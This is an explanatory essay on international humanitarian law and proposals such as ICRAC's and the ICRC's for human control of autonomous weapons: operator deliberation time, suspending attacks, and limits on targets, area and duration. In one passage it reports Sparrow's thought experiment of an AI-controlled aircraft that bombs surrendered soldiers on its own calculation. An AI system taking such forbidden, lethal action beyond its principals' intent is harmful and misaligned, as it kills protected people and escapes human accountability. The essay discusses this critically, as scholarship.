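# Rules for human operators of autonomous weapons: time to deliberate and the means to suspend an attack

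## Autonomous weapons, their operators and the existing duty to call off an attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies or selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. United Nations documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The definition covers some old and simple weapons, such as mines that explode when a vehicle passes over them, and warships' rapid-fire anti-missile guns when the crew sets them to fire automatically. Newer examples include certain loitering munitions, small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle over an area until their sensors detect a target.

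Critics of autonomous weapons, among them the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, hold that a human must judge each use of force and answer for it. Since the mid-2010s, they and a number of governments have tried to turn that principle into rules for the operator, the person who activates, supervises or can stop the weapon. One proposed rule would require that the operator have enough time to deliberate before the weapon applies force, and another that the operator be able to suspend an attack rapidly. No treaty imposes either requirement for autonomous weapons. But international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already obliges attackers to call off an attack that proves unlawful, and much of the dispute is about how far that existing duty extends.

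### An attack from planning to impact

Suppose an army with loitering munitions wants to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's air defences. In the planning stage, a commander and staff gather intelligence, decide whether the radars are worth attacking, estimate how many civilians live or travel nearby, and choose a loitering munition over an alternative, such as a missile aimed at known coordinates. They also limit the munition to an area, a period of time and a target profile, which is a generalised description of what the weapon should strike (here, the signal that one model of radar emits). Human judgement has its widest scope at this stage, because every element of the attack is still open and the staff may have days to deliberate.

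Next, an operator, who may be far junior to the commander, activates the munition by launching it. From then on, it can find and hit a target without human help. It searches the area with its sensors, and when a reading fits the profile, it identifies the source as a target. If several sources fit, it selects one. It then engages the target by diving and exploding.

After activation, the operator can still intervene, but only through a communications link. While the munition searches, the operator can recall it or shrink the search area, for example if refugees have stopped beside the radar. Once it has selected a target, an operator who sees the sensor picture can compare it with what the planners expected and reject the target. Some designs allow an abort even during the dive. If an enemy jams the link, the operator can do none of this, and the only remaining safeguard is whatever the maker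 built in, such as a timer that disarms the warhead.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, centres its analysis on what planners do not know. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, the ICRC writes that people who activate an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when. Planners using the missile approve a specific target, while those using the loitering munition approve only a description of one.

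### Approval, veto and activation alone

Human involvement after launch takes three forms, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

Where an operator must approve each engagement, no strike takes place if the operator does nothing. The munition reports a radar and waits. The operator can deliberate for as long as the radar stays where it is and the munition has fuel. Strictly speaking, a weapon used this way is not autonomous, because a human intervenes between activation and the use of force. Some systems can switch between modes, however, so whether they meet the definition may depend on the mode in use.

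When a supervisor has a veto, by contrast, the strike goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it, so the time to think is limited by the weapon's pace. Most current use is of this kind. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Its examples are ships' close-in guns and the active protection systems that shield armoured vehicles from incoming projectiles. Militaries generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out.

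An operator who only activates the weapon cannot control it afterwards, so all deliberation has to happen before activation and only a built-in mechanism can end the attack early. Landmines are the clearest example. The ICRC sees military interest shifting towards swarms, offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, and a wider range of targets. It fears that these trends will erode the limits that armed forces now observe.

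### Distinction, proportionality and Article 57

Three bodies of rules govern any attack, whatever the weapon. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a target can lose its status. The ICRC explains that a civilian truck an army borrows to carry troops is a military objective only while it is used that way. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains protection within seconds.

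The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The judgement depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, and there is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. This judgement can also become outdated. If a bus pulls up next to the radar, an attack that was proportionate a minute earlier may no longer be.

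The remaining rules, on precautions in attack, turn these two prohibitions into steps an attacker must take. Article 57 of the Protocol lists these precautions. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, a term that covers troop movements and manoeuvres as well as attacks (Quéguiner, 2006, *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*).

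Paragraph 2(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is not specially protected. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must refrain from launching an attack they expect to be disproportionate. Quéguiner's examples of precautions in the choice of methods include the American decision in 2003 to bomb Iraqi cities at night where possible, when people had left the streets. Under paragraph 2(c), attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. When several targets offer a similar advantage, paragraph 3 obliges the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Paragraph 4 requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air,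 and under paragraph 5 nothing in the article may be read as permission to attack civilians.

Paragraph 2(b) requires that an attack "be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it enjoys special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike 2(a), which applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, 2(b) does not specify who must act. Quéguiner takes it to bind every level of command, above all the people carrying out the attack. For example, a tank driver with orders to fire on a bridge may see fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. The driver may not assume that headquarters has allowed for them, and must at least hold fire until they can leave or until a superior confirms the order in light of the new facts.

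Two incidents from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, both in Quéguiner's account, illustrate this duty. On 14 April, planners began to doubt that a convoy they had been striking was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that civilian vehicles were mixed in with military ones, and cancelled all further attacks. In Quéguiner's view, the pause was right but did not excuse the planners if they should have had doubts before the first wave. In the other case, which NATO described at a press briefing that month, a pilot had already launched a weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby. He steered the weapon off target and let it explode in the woods. An attack can therefore be suspended even after the weapon is released, provided that an operator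 is watching and can still control it.

### What "feasible" allows and what the article leaves open

Much of Article 57 depends on the word "feasible", and states have argued over its meaning from the start. The usual definition is what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. When Britain signed the Protocol, its declaration mentioned circumstances relevant to the success of military operations, which critics read as a licence to put military interests first. Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified, as Quéguiner recounts. *Precautions in attack*, an entry in the ICRC's legal casebook, still lists the urgency of destroying the target and the protection of the attacker's own forces among the factors that determine what is feasible.

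Article 57 sets no minimum time for taking precautions, so the time required depends on the urgency of the attack. An attacker who has days must use them well, but may work faster if the target will vanish in minutes. Quéguiner accepts that sudden targets call for faster analysis against criteria fixed beforehand, as long as some room for precautions remains. He cites Human Rights Watch's account of Iraq in 2003, according to which American estimates of civilian harm worked rather well for targets planned in advance, but targets that emerged suddenly left too little time for precise estimates, which often led to disproportionate bombing.

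The article also does not require any technical means of stopping an attack, such as a radio link, an abort command or a self-destruct timer. Armies have never understood it as a ban on artillery shells, which nobody can recall. The duty in 2(b) applies when something "becomes apparent", but the text does not specify to whom, or whether anyone has to be watching. This question hardly arises with a crewed aircraft, but if a munition searches alone for six hours and sends nothing back, the facts that ought to end the attack may never become apparent to anybody.

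The ICRC tries to close this gap by interpreting the existing rules. It argues that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. If an autonomous weapon works too fast for a person to intervene, the duty to choose means carefully may oblige the attacker to use a slower weapon or another method, where one is feasible and would spare civilians. The ICRC also concludes that designers need to let the user monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time, or else equip it with an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup that switches it off. These are serious arguments from the existing text, but they are one organisation's reading, and the ICRC asks states for a new treaty in the same paper, partly because governments disagree about what the present rules require.

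Views also differ on who owes the duty. A speaker at Sanremo, in a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), described precautions as a continuous obligation for whoever has the authority and practical capability to take them, lasting until the attack and sometimes through it. However, some parties to the Protocol have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command.

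Some military powers are not parties to the Protocol, which had 175 parties by June 2025, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. These states still have the duty under customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states and binds them regardless of ratification. Henckaerts, who summarised the ICRC's study of customary IHL in 2005, lists rules that closely follow Article 57 and apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. Under the treaty, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", whereas customary Rule 19 obliges each party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend it. This difference matters for autonomous weapons because a state outside the Protocol could argue that stopping a munition with no communications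 link was never feasible. Its critics would have to reply that it should have chosen another munition. Governments also do not accept every rule on the ICRC's list. The United States has reportedly denied that the duty to choose the least harmful of several targets is customary law.

### "Attack" and "engagement"

All these duties apply to an "attack", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". An engagement is one application of force to one target, and a single attack may contain many engagements. The difference seldom causes problems with a rifle or a bomb, but it does with a weapon that patrols for three hours and can strike ten vehicles. It is unclear whether the operator of such a weapon has launched one attack or ten, and whether the attack began at activation or when the sensors found the first vehicle.

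The ICRC acknowledges that views differ. It holds that each time the weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, and that every one of these attacks begins at activation, because that is the last moment at which a human assessment is certain to be possible. On this view, the user must be satisfied before activation that any strike the weapon might make in the area during the three hours would be lawful, and the duty to cancel or suspend applies throughout the search, even before the weapon has found anything. If the attack began only when the sensors found a vehicle, that duty would apply for perhaps a few seconds.

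Whether strikes count as one attack or several also affects proportionality. Several states insist on assessing military advantage for the attack "as a whole". The ICRC allows this for strikes that belong together, such as those on the radars of one air-defence system, but holds that an attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Unconnected strikes need separate justification, even when they come from the same weapon on the same flight.

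### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Governments have discussed what to add to these rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision by formally objecting. Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons ran from 2014 to 2016, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met since 2017, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The GGE also works by consensus. Its 2020 session closed in April 2021 without a substantive report, and later in 2021 it could not agree on how to present its conclusions. In 2023 the parties instructed it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether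 the result would be a treaty. The chair's successive drafts of those elements, known as the rolling text, are not binding. They would become law only if the parties adopted them as a protocol, which would bind only the states that consented to it. States can also negotiate outside the CCW. A large majority judged its 1996 restrictions on landmines too weak, and in 1997 those governments concluded a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

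## The case for deliberation and a means of stopping in every attack

The academics Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in September 2009 to campaign against autonomous weapons, and soon called for talks on a prohibition. Governments first met to discuss the weapons in Geneva in May 2014. At that meeting, ICRAC presented a short list of conditions for human control, including time to deliberate and a means of rapidly suspending an attack. The list grew out of moral and technical objections to the weapons, and the case for each condition depends on how closely it is tied to one of those objections.

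### The moral and technical objections

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people, and if it learns from experience, they could not have predicted its choices. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as any officer does who fires artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, a court would be punishing the officer for a choice someone in that position could not control.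 Charging the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical because in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death. He regards this as the least that one side owes its enemies, and thinks the relatives of the dead have a right to know who was responsible and why. He compares these weapons most closely to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but are too young to bear the blame.

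Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than the article's title suggests. It applies only to machines whose behaviour a commander cannot predict, so it probably does not cover a munition that homes in on one model of radar. Sparrow accepts that the fire-and-forget weapons of 2007 raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Other philosophers dispute the claim that a commander cannot fairly be held responsible for an unpredictable weapon.

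A different objection is that killing requires a human decision even if somebody could be held responsible for the result. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates the empirical question of whether a machine could apply the law of war acceptably from the moral question of whether it should. He doubts that a machine could. To decide whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, for example, a soldier has to judge how much harm the person's act is likely to do, how directly it would cause that harm, and whether it is meant to support one side. But Asaro's main argument does not depend on how well machines perform. In his view, the law obliges combatants to consider the human lives an attack may take, and no calculation can fulfil that duty for them. He compares this to a court, where due process means that people weigh the case. He concludes that a human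 must judge the legitimacy of lethal force "in each and every case".

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument to governments in a 2013 UN report. He wrote that decisions over life and death may require compassion and intuition, which humans at least might possess and robots do not. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes his remark that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power of life and death over people. He granted that robots do not act from panic or revenge, and that a robot can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot a stranger, but he still asked for a moratorium. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), uses the term "prudential judgment"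 for what machines lack, meaning the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation.

Critics answer that ordinary weapons do no better by this standard. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, argues that there is no real difference in respect for enemy combatants between using autonomous weapons and using accepted ones. This argument has some force, since an artillery crew seldom knows whom its shells will kill. To defend his position, Asaro would have to explain why a crew's decision to shell a position counts as a human judgement about the lives at stake when a decision to launch an autonomous weapon does not.

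The remaining objection is technical. In a statement to the Geneva meeting on 14 May, ICRAC (2014) warned that an enemy could trick an autonomous weapon into firing on the wrong target and that nobody can know how such weapons will interact with an opponent's secret algorithms. It added that testing for unanticipated circumstances is not viable. ICRAC also thought that computers were unlikely to distinguish soldiers from civilians or judge proportionality "within the foreseeable future". That forecast becomes less convincing as the technology improves. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives a version of the objection that would still apply. Testers had made image-recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even if a weapon made fewer mistakes overall than soldiers do, it might still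 make some that any soldier would have caught.

### Article 36 and the person who only presses a button

According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, "meaningful human control" became the main point of common ground at the 2014 meeting. Article 36, a British organisation, had brought the phrase into use the year before. In *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, delivered at a campaign event in Geneva, Boillot (2014) said that existing law implies human control but does not explicitly require it.

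In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper written with Article 36, Roff and Moyes (2016) derive the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control. They explain that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to define the control they want.

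Asaro wrote in 2012 that it would be easy to put a poorly trained person in front of a stream of designated targets and have that person authorise each strike. Someone who must decide rapidly, or without the relevant information, may be no better than an automaton. He argued that a human decision-maker is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and must also have training, information, accountability and "sufficient time to be deliberative". Heyns had the same worry about supervisors with a veto. If a robot decides in nanoseconds, using data that the supervisor cannot access, the supervisor may have no real power to override it.

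Roff and Moyes's own requirements are looser. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a potential for timely intervention, and accountability. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and where a system works faster than humans can, another system or process may intervene. They are stricter in requiring human control over each individual attack. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and a general's approval of a campaign does not count as control over the attacks within it. They fear that armies will otherwise use the word "attack" for operations over larger areas and longer periods, until commanders know too little to predict what the weapon will do.

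### Sharkey's five levels of control

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Sharkey draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of reasoning to explain why a token human is not enough. Fast, automatic reasoning works for riding a bicycle or playing tennis, he writes, but a diplomatic decision needs slow deliberation. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly can easily disrupt it, and automatic reasoning then takes over.

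Automatic reasoning is badly suited to choosing targets. It suppresses doubt, so a possible legitimate target looks like a certain one. People reasoning this way also invent causes and intentions, so an observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. Automatic reasoning also makes operators more likely to accept whatever a computer suggests, a tendency known as automation bias, and less likely to consider what evidence they are missing. For example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile to an observer who hasn't seen the wolf hunting his goats.

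Sharkey applies this to five levels of control, which he adapted from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
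| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

At level 1, the human knows the target area at the time of the attack, has time to weigh the target and can call the attack off. A list of targets is riskier, especially a ranked one, because a hurried operator will tend to pick the target at the top. Sharkey rejects approval of a single target because of automation bias, which had appeared in experiments with an interface for Tomahawk missiles. A short veto period makes the bias worse. The attack also goes ahead if the human is unsure, which in his view undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. He cites the American Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in the Iraq war, killing three people, as an example of what a fast veto can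 lead to. He rejects level 5 because the weapon both selects the target and applies the force.

Levels 2 and 3 differ only slightly. An officer who has two days to approve one target may deliberate far more than one who picks from a list in ten seconds, and Sharkey says that automation bias threatens both. His scale mixes the question of who proposes the target with that of how long the human has to consider it, though only the definition of level 4 mentions time. Only levels 4 and 5 describe autonomous weapons in the strict sense, so Sharkey would prohibit not just autonomous weapons but also some systems in which a human approves every strike.

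### How ICRAC worded its conditions

Sharkey's guidelines end with five conditions. A commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area and its context, be able to perceive and react to changes since the attack was planned, and take an active mental part in the attack. They should have enough time to deliberate on the nature of the targets, whether attacking them is necessary and appropriate, and the likely incidental and possible accidental effects. They should also have "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack".

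ICRAC had set out much the same content as three conditions in its statement of 14 May 2014, calling them the minimum for meaningful control. Asaro read out another three-part version for ICRAC in March 2019. The versions differ only slightly, but some of the differences matter.

| | May 2014 | April 2018 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "must" | "should" | "will" |
| Person named | Commander "(or operator)", for awareness and reaction only | "A commander or operator", for all five conditions | As in 2014 |
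| Awareness | Of the target area | When initiating "a specific attack" | For "each and every attack" |
| Deliberation | On "the target" | On "targets" | On "any target", in "every attack" |
| Suspension | Of "the attack" | Of "the attack" | Of "every attack" |

Under the 2014 wording, one could argue that a staff only had to deliberate once, while planning an operation. The phrase "every attack" rules that out, and Asaro told delegates that ICRAC wanted clear judgements about each attack "at the time of that attack". How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as a single attack, which Roff and Moyes treat as a partly open question. If every engagement counted as a separate attack, a human would have to deliberate before each strike, and hardly any autonomous weapon could comply. If ten strikes on one convoy form a single attack, one period of deliberation might cover them all,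 although the words "any target" suggest it would not. ICRAC accepts the stricter result, and Asaro said that states that wanted genuine human control would by definition not be using autonomous weapons.

ICRAC's closing statement (2014) accepts that a ban might allow "certain purely defensive, automated systems", an exception that ICRAC's conditions do not mention. Its statement two days earlier gave Phalanx, Mantis and C-RAM as examples of guns that fire at incoming shells and missiles while people watch, ready to shut them down. Such guns have a means of rapid suspension, but their operators have no time to deliberate about each shell.

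The wording also leaves unclear who must do what. A commander might deliberate while an operator at another base holds the abort control, and the phrase "commander (or operator)" does not settle whether this is enough. The 2014 and 2019 versions of the condition on suspension require only that a means exist, without specifying who must control it. But ICRAC's list goes further than Article 57, because it would require attackers to have a means of suspending an attack and someone in a position to notice when they should, with no exception for cases where this is not feasible. Asaro offered the conditions as a starting point for negotiating a treaty.

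### Which objection supports which condition

Amoroso and Tamburrini, an international lawyer and a philosopher of science, sort the objections by the role that each gives to the human. The human must be a "fail-safe actor" who prevents unlawful harm, because machines may cause such harm or fail in unforeseen ways. The human must also be an "accountability attractor", whose part in the attack justifies a criminal charge if the weapon does what would be a war crime, because a court may otherwise find nobody to hold responsible. Finally, the human must be a "moral agency enactor", because human dignity demands that moral agents make decisions about life and death. They do not match these roles to ICRAC's conditions one by one, but doing so shows where the argument is strong and where it needs more support.

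A fail-safe actor has to know what is happening around the target, notice when it changes and be able to act on it, so the role fairly directly supports requiring awareness, the ability to react and a means of suspension. It does not by itself show that the actor must be human, since Roff and Moyes would in some cases accept another system in the role. The case for a human also needs the premise that people notice failures that engineered safeguards miss, which Amoroso and Tamburrini defend on the ground that humans and machines err in different ways. A means of suspension helps only if the error becomes apparent before impact. The fail-safe role supports time for deliberation only if operators with more time catch more errors, which is a question for experiments.

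Accountability is a reason to require awareness and active participation, because it is hard to blame people for what they could not know or influence. Asaro observes that we also hold people less responsible for decisions they made in a rush or under extreme stress, so it is irresponsible to design a system that forces them to decide that way. This is a good reason to give somebody time to deliberate, but not necessarily during every attack. An officer might study an empty stretch of sea for two days, then launch a weapon that can strike only warships there for the next five minutes, and still be able to answer for the result. The case for fresh deliberation in every attack also depends on the possibility that circumstances will change in ways the officer could not foresee. That is plausible for the Israeli Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, during which an enemy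 may move a radar next to a school.

A power to suspend an attack can lead to unfair blame. A supervisor with half a second to veto a strike has no real control over it but is easy to blame afterwards. Punishing that supervisor would repeat the injustice to soldiers that Sparrow warned about.

The argument from moral agency most directly supports requiring deliberation in every attack. If a person must decide on each killing, planners must do more than approve a description of the target. But the argument is about people, while ICRAC's conditions also cover attacks on unoccupied radars and incoming missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend the argument to decisions about people's property, where an appeal to dignity is much weaker.

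Moral agency also does not determine how long the human needs. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count it as meaningful control when a fighter pilot has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft and relies entirely on sensors and computers. Their definition requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators, but it does not require a period for deliberation or a means of aborting. The step from "a human must decide" to "a human must have time to deliberate" depends on Sharkey's psychology, particularly his claim that a hurried person mostly accepts a computer's suggestion. Dignity gives little support for requiring a means of suspension, except where the facts change after the decision, for example when a soldier surrenders while the weapon is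 in flight.

### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

The objections thus apply much more strongly to some weapons than to others, which makes a single rule for all of them difficult to defend. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject uniform rules for this reason. They think that relying on control at the planning stage, as the Dutch government had proposed, is too permissive, but that a ban on all autonomy would needlessly outlaw anti-missile guns. Their alternative, first set out in a working paper for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), is strict control by default. A human would have to choose the target, as at Sharkey's levels 1 and 2, unless states had agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use.

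Each exception would take the form of an if-then rule. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission and targets, where it operates, and how it works, and the "then" part states the level of control required. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and its surroundings are predictable, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. To make this possible, Amoroso and Tamburrini altered Sharkey's level 4, which gives the human a "restricted time to veto". Their version refers to a supervisor who can override the program and abort the attack, and omits the time limit, the feature Sharkey most objected to. In practice, though, an incoming missile would still leave the supervisor little time.

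Sharkey's level 3, in which a human approves a target that the program has selected, would suffice in two situations. One is an attack on a target that planners have already chosen, where the operator need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The other is an attack on people, or on vehicles and sites with people in them, in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Someone must still check whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering. If a weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, its behaviour is harder to predict, which favours the stricter levels.

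Full autonomy after launch would be unacceptable unless the limits on area and time were so tight that the human was really choosing the targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast two cases. In one, an operator chooses the targets by firing a salvo at a specific line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. In the other, a British Brimstone missile searches a designated "kill box" for anything that fits its target profile. They think the missile has in effect made the choice here, though they call the case borderline. An earlier Brimstone worked only in autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had to modify it to let a human select the target with a laser.

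The proposal also covers training and design. Operators would need information they can understand and an explanation of why the machine proposes a target. Otherwise, approving an attack would again be just pressing a button. *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), a shorter paper by Amoroso and Tamburrini, suggests writing the moral objections into a treaty's preamble to guide its interpretation.

The default matters most for weapons that negotiators have not foreseen. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would permit the rest under constraints. Amoroso and Tamburrini would prohibit whatever states had not expressly allowed, which makes it harder for one government to field a new weapon and argue about it later. They hope that exceptions will win over military powers that fear for their missile defences. But an exception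 would need consensus, so a single state could hold it up while the strict rule applied. A government that relies on Phalanx would therefore have good reason to demand its exception before accepting the default.

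## The case for controlling a weapon's effects through limits on its use

ICRAC's conditions would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon. Like ICRAC, the ICRC wants a treaty and holds that humans must make the legal judgements, but it would let armed forces keep many of the autonomous weapons they have. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper, describes the aim as preventing the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, including those that are unpredictable or that target people. A treaty would restrict the rest by target, time, place and number of strikes.

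Since 2015, the ICRC has urged governments to agree on limits. It left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice until May 2021, when it came out in favour of new binding rules (ICRC, 2021).

### What the law requires a human to control

At the GGE's session in the late summer of 2026, the ICRC's representative told governments that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the representative named Switzerland, Ireland and France among the states that had made the same point that morning. In the ICRC's view, existing law already requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

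The distinction matters most for weapons that act faster than people can. At the same session, Singapore objected to a proposal that humans remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation, because an air-defence crew may have only seconds before a missile arrives. A rule about effects would not require the crew to intervene against each missile. The crew might comply by setting the gun to fire only at objects with the speed and size of a missile, in airspace closed to civilian aircraft.

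*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gives three reasons why limits on the use of autonomous weapons are necessary. Legal rules such as proportionality require value judgements, while an autonomous weapon works from technical indicators such as heat, shape or speed. The law also requires decisions that fit the situation, but programmers and users set the weapon's criteria before they know when and where it will strike. Finally, users can limit a weapon's effects only if they can foresee them, which is especially hard if the weapon keeps learning after activation.

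The experts at the study's 2019 workshop disagreed about how lasting these difficulties are. Some expected technology to overcome them, so that a more sophisticated weapon would need less control by its user. Others thought the law demands human judgement however capable the weapon becomes. Both groups accepted the same minimum for the present: control over the weapon's settings, control over its operating environment, and human supervision. A government can therefore support the ICRC's limits without taking a view on the future of artificial intelligence. But the agreement may not last, because a government that shares the first group's view will want to relax the limits as its weapons improve.

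Proponents of autonomous weapons often say that machines will obey the law better than soldiers do. The ICRC considers this the wrong comparison, because humans launch the weapon in either case. It instead compares people attacking targets they have chosen with people attacking targets they have not specifically chosen, and concludes that autonomy can only make a commander's existing difficulties worse. But whether autonomy adds to the danger depends partly on the weapon it replaces. The ICRC's argument is persuasive when the alternative is a weapon whose operator can see the target, and less so when it is a missile aimed at a radar's coordinates from several hours earlier. That missile will hit the spot even if the radar has left, whereas a munition that has to detect the radar's signal would not strike.

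### What each limit is for

The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars, warships and incoming missiles. Other objects, such as a hotel that houses troops for a week, become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 contrasts a weapon that looks for one type of enemy submarine with one that looks for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger the second. Military objectives by nature are thus easier for sensors to recognise, and their legal status is less likely to change between launch and strike. Boulanin and colleagues add that users may be able to program a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools.

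A limit on targets does much less for proportionality. A tank still matches the target profile when a bus pulls up beside it, because the profile doesn't account for nearby buses. The ICRC therefore also wants to keep autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are absent. Its examples are the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, a fenced military compound, and an air exclusion zone. This is probably the most demanding item on the list for armed forces, because it would bar autonomous weapons from most fighting in towns, even against tanks.

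Limiting how long an autonomous weapon operates, and over how wide an area, helps the user know enough about the place to be reasonably certain at launch that the attack will be lawful. These limits also make the weapon easier to supervise and reduce the risk that circumstances will change during the attack. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons already operate in autonomous mode only for short periods, and that many are fixed in place. But it expects future ones to be more mobile, cover wider areas for longer and make multiple strikes.

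A cap on the number of engagements limits the risk of error that builds up over repeated strikes. For example, if each strike had a 1% chance of hitting something protected, and the errors were independent, a weapon that made 20 strikes would have an 18% chance of hitting something protected at least once. The errors may not be independent, since a flaw in the target profile can affect every strike. In that case, the cap limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake before anyone notices.

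The ICRC's list changed between 2021 and 2025. It became stricter about targets and civilians, but more flexible about supervision.

| Subject | May 2021 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limits, "such as" a restriction to military objectives by nature | Military objectives by nature only |
| Duration and area | Limits on both | Limits on both |
| Number of strikes | Limits on "scale of use" | Limits on scale, including the number of engagements |
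| Civilians | Limits, "such as" a restriction to places without them | Only where civilians and civilian objects are absent |
| Supervision | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | The same "to the maximum extent feasible", otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

### Judging every possible strike before activation

Under this approach, the user deliberates mostly before activation and has to judge every strike the weapon might make. The ICRC expects the user to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes, and to understand how the sensors work and whether darkness, bad weather or enemy decoys could mislead them. It considers this feasible only if strict limits keep the range of possible strikes small.

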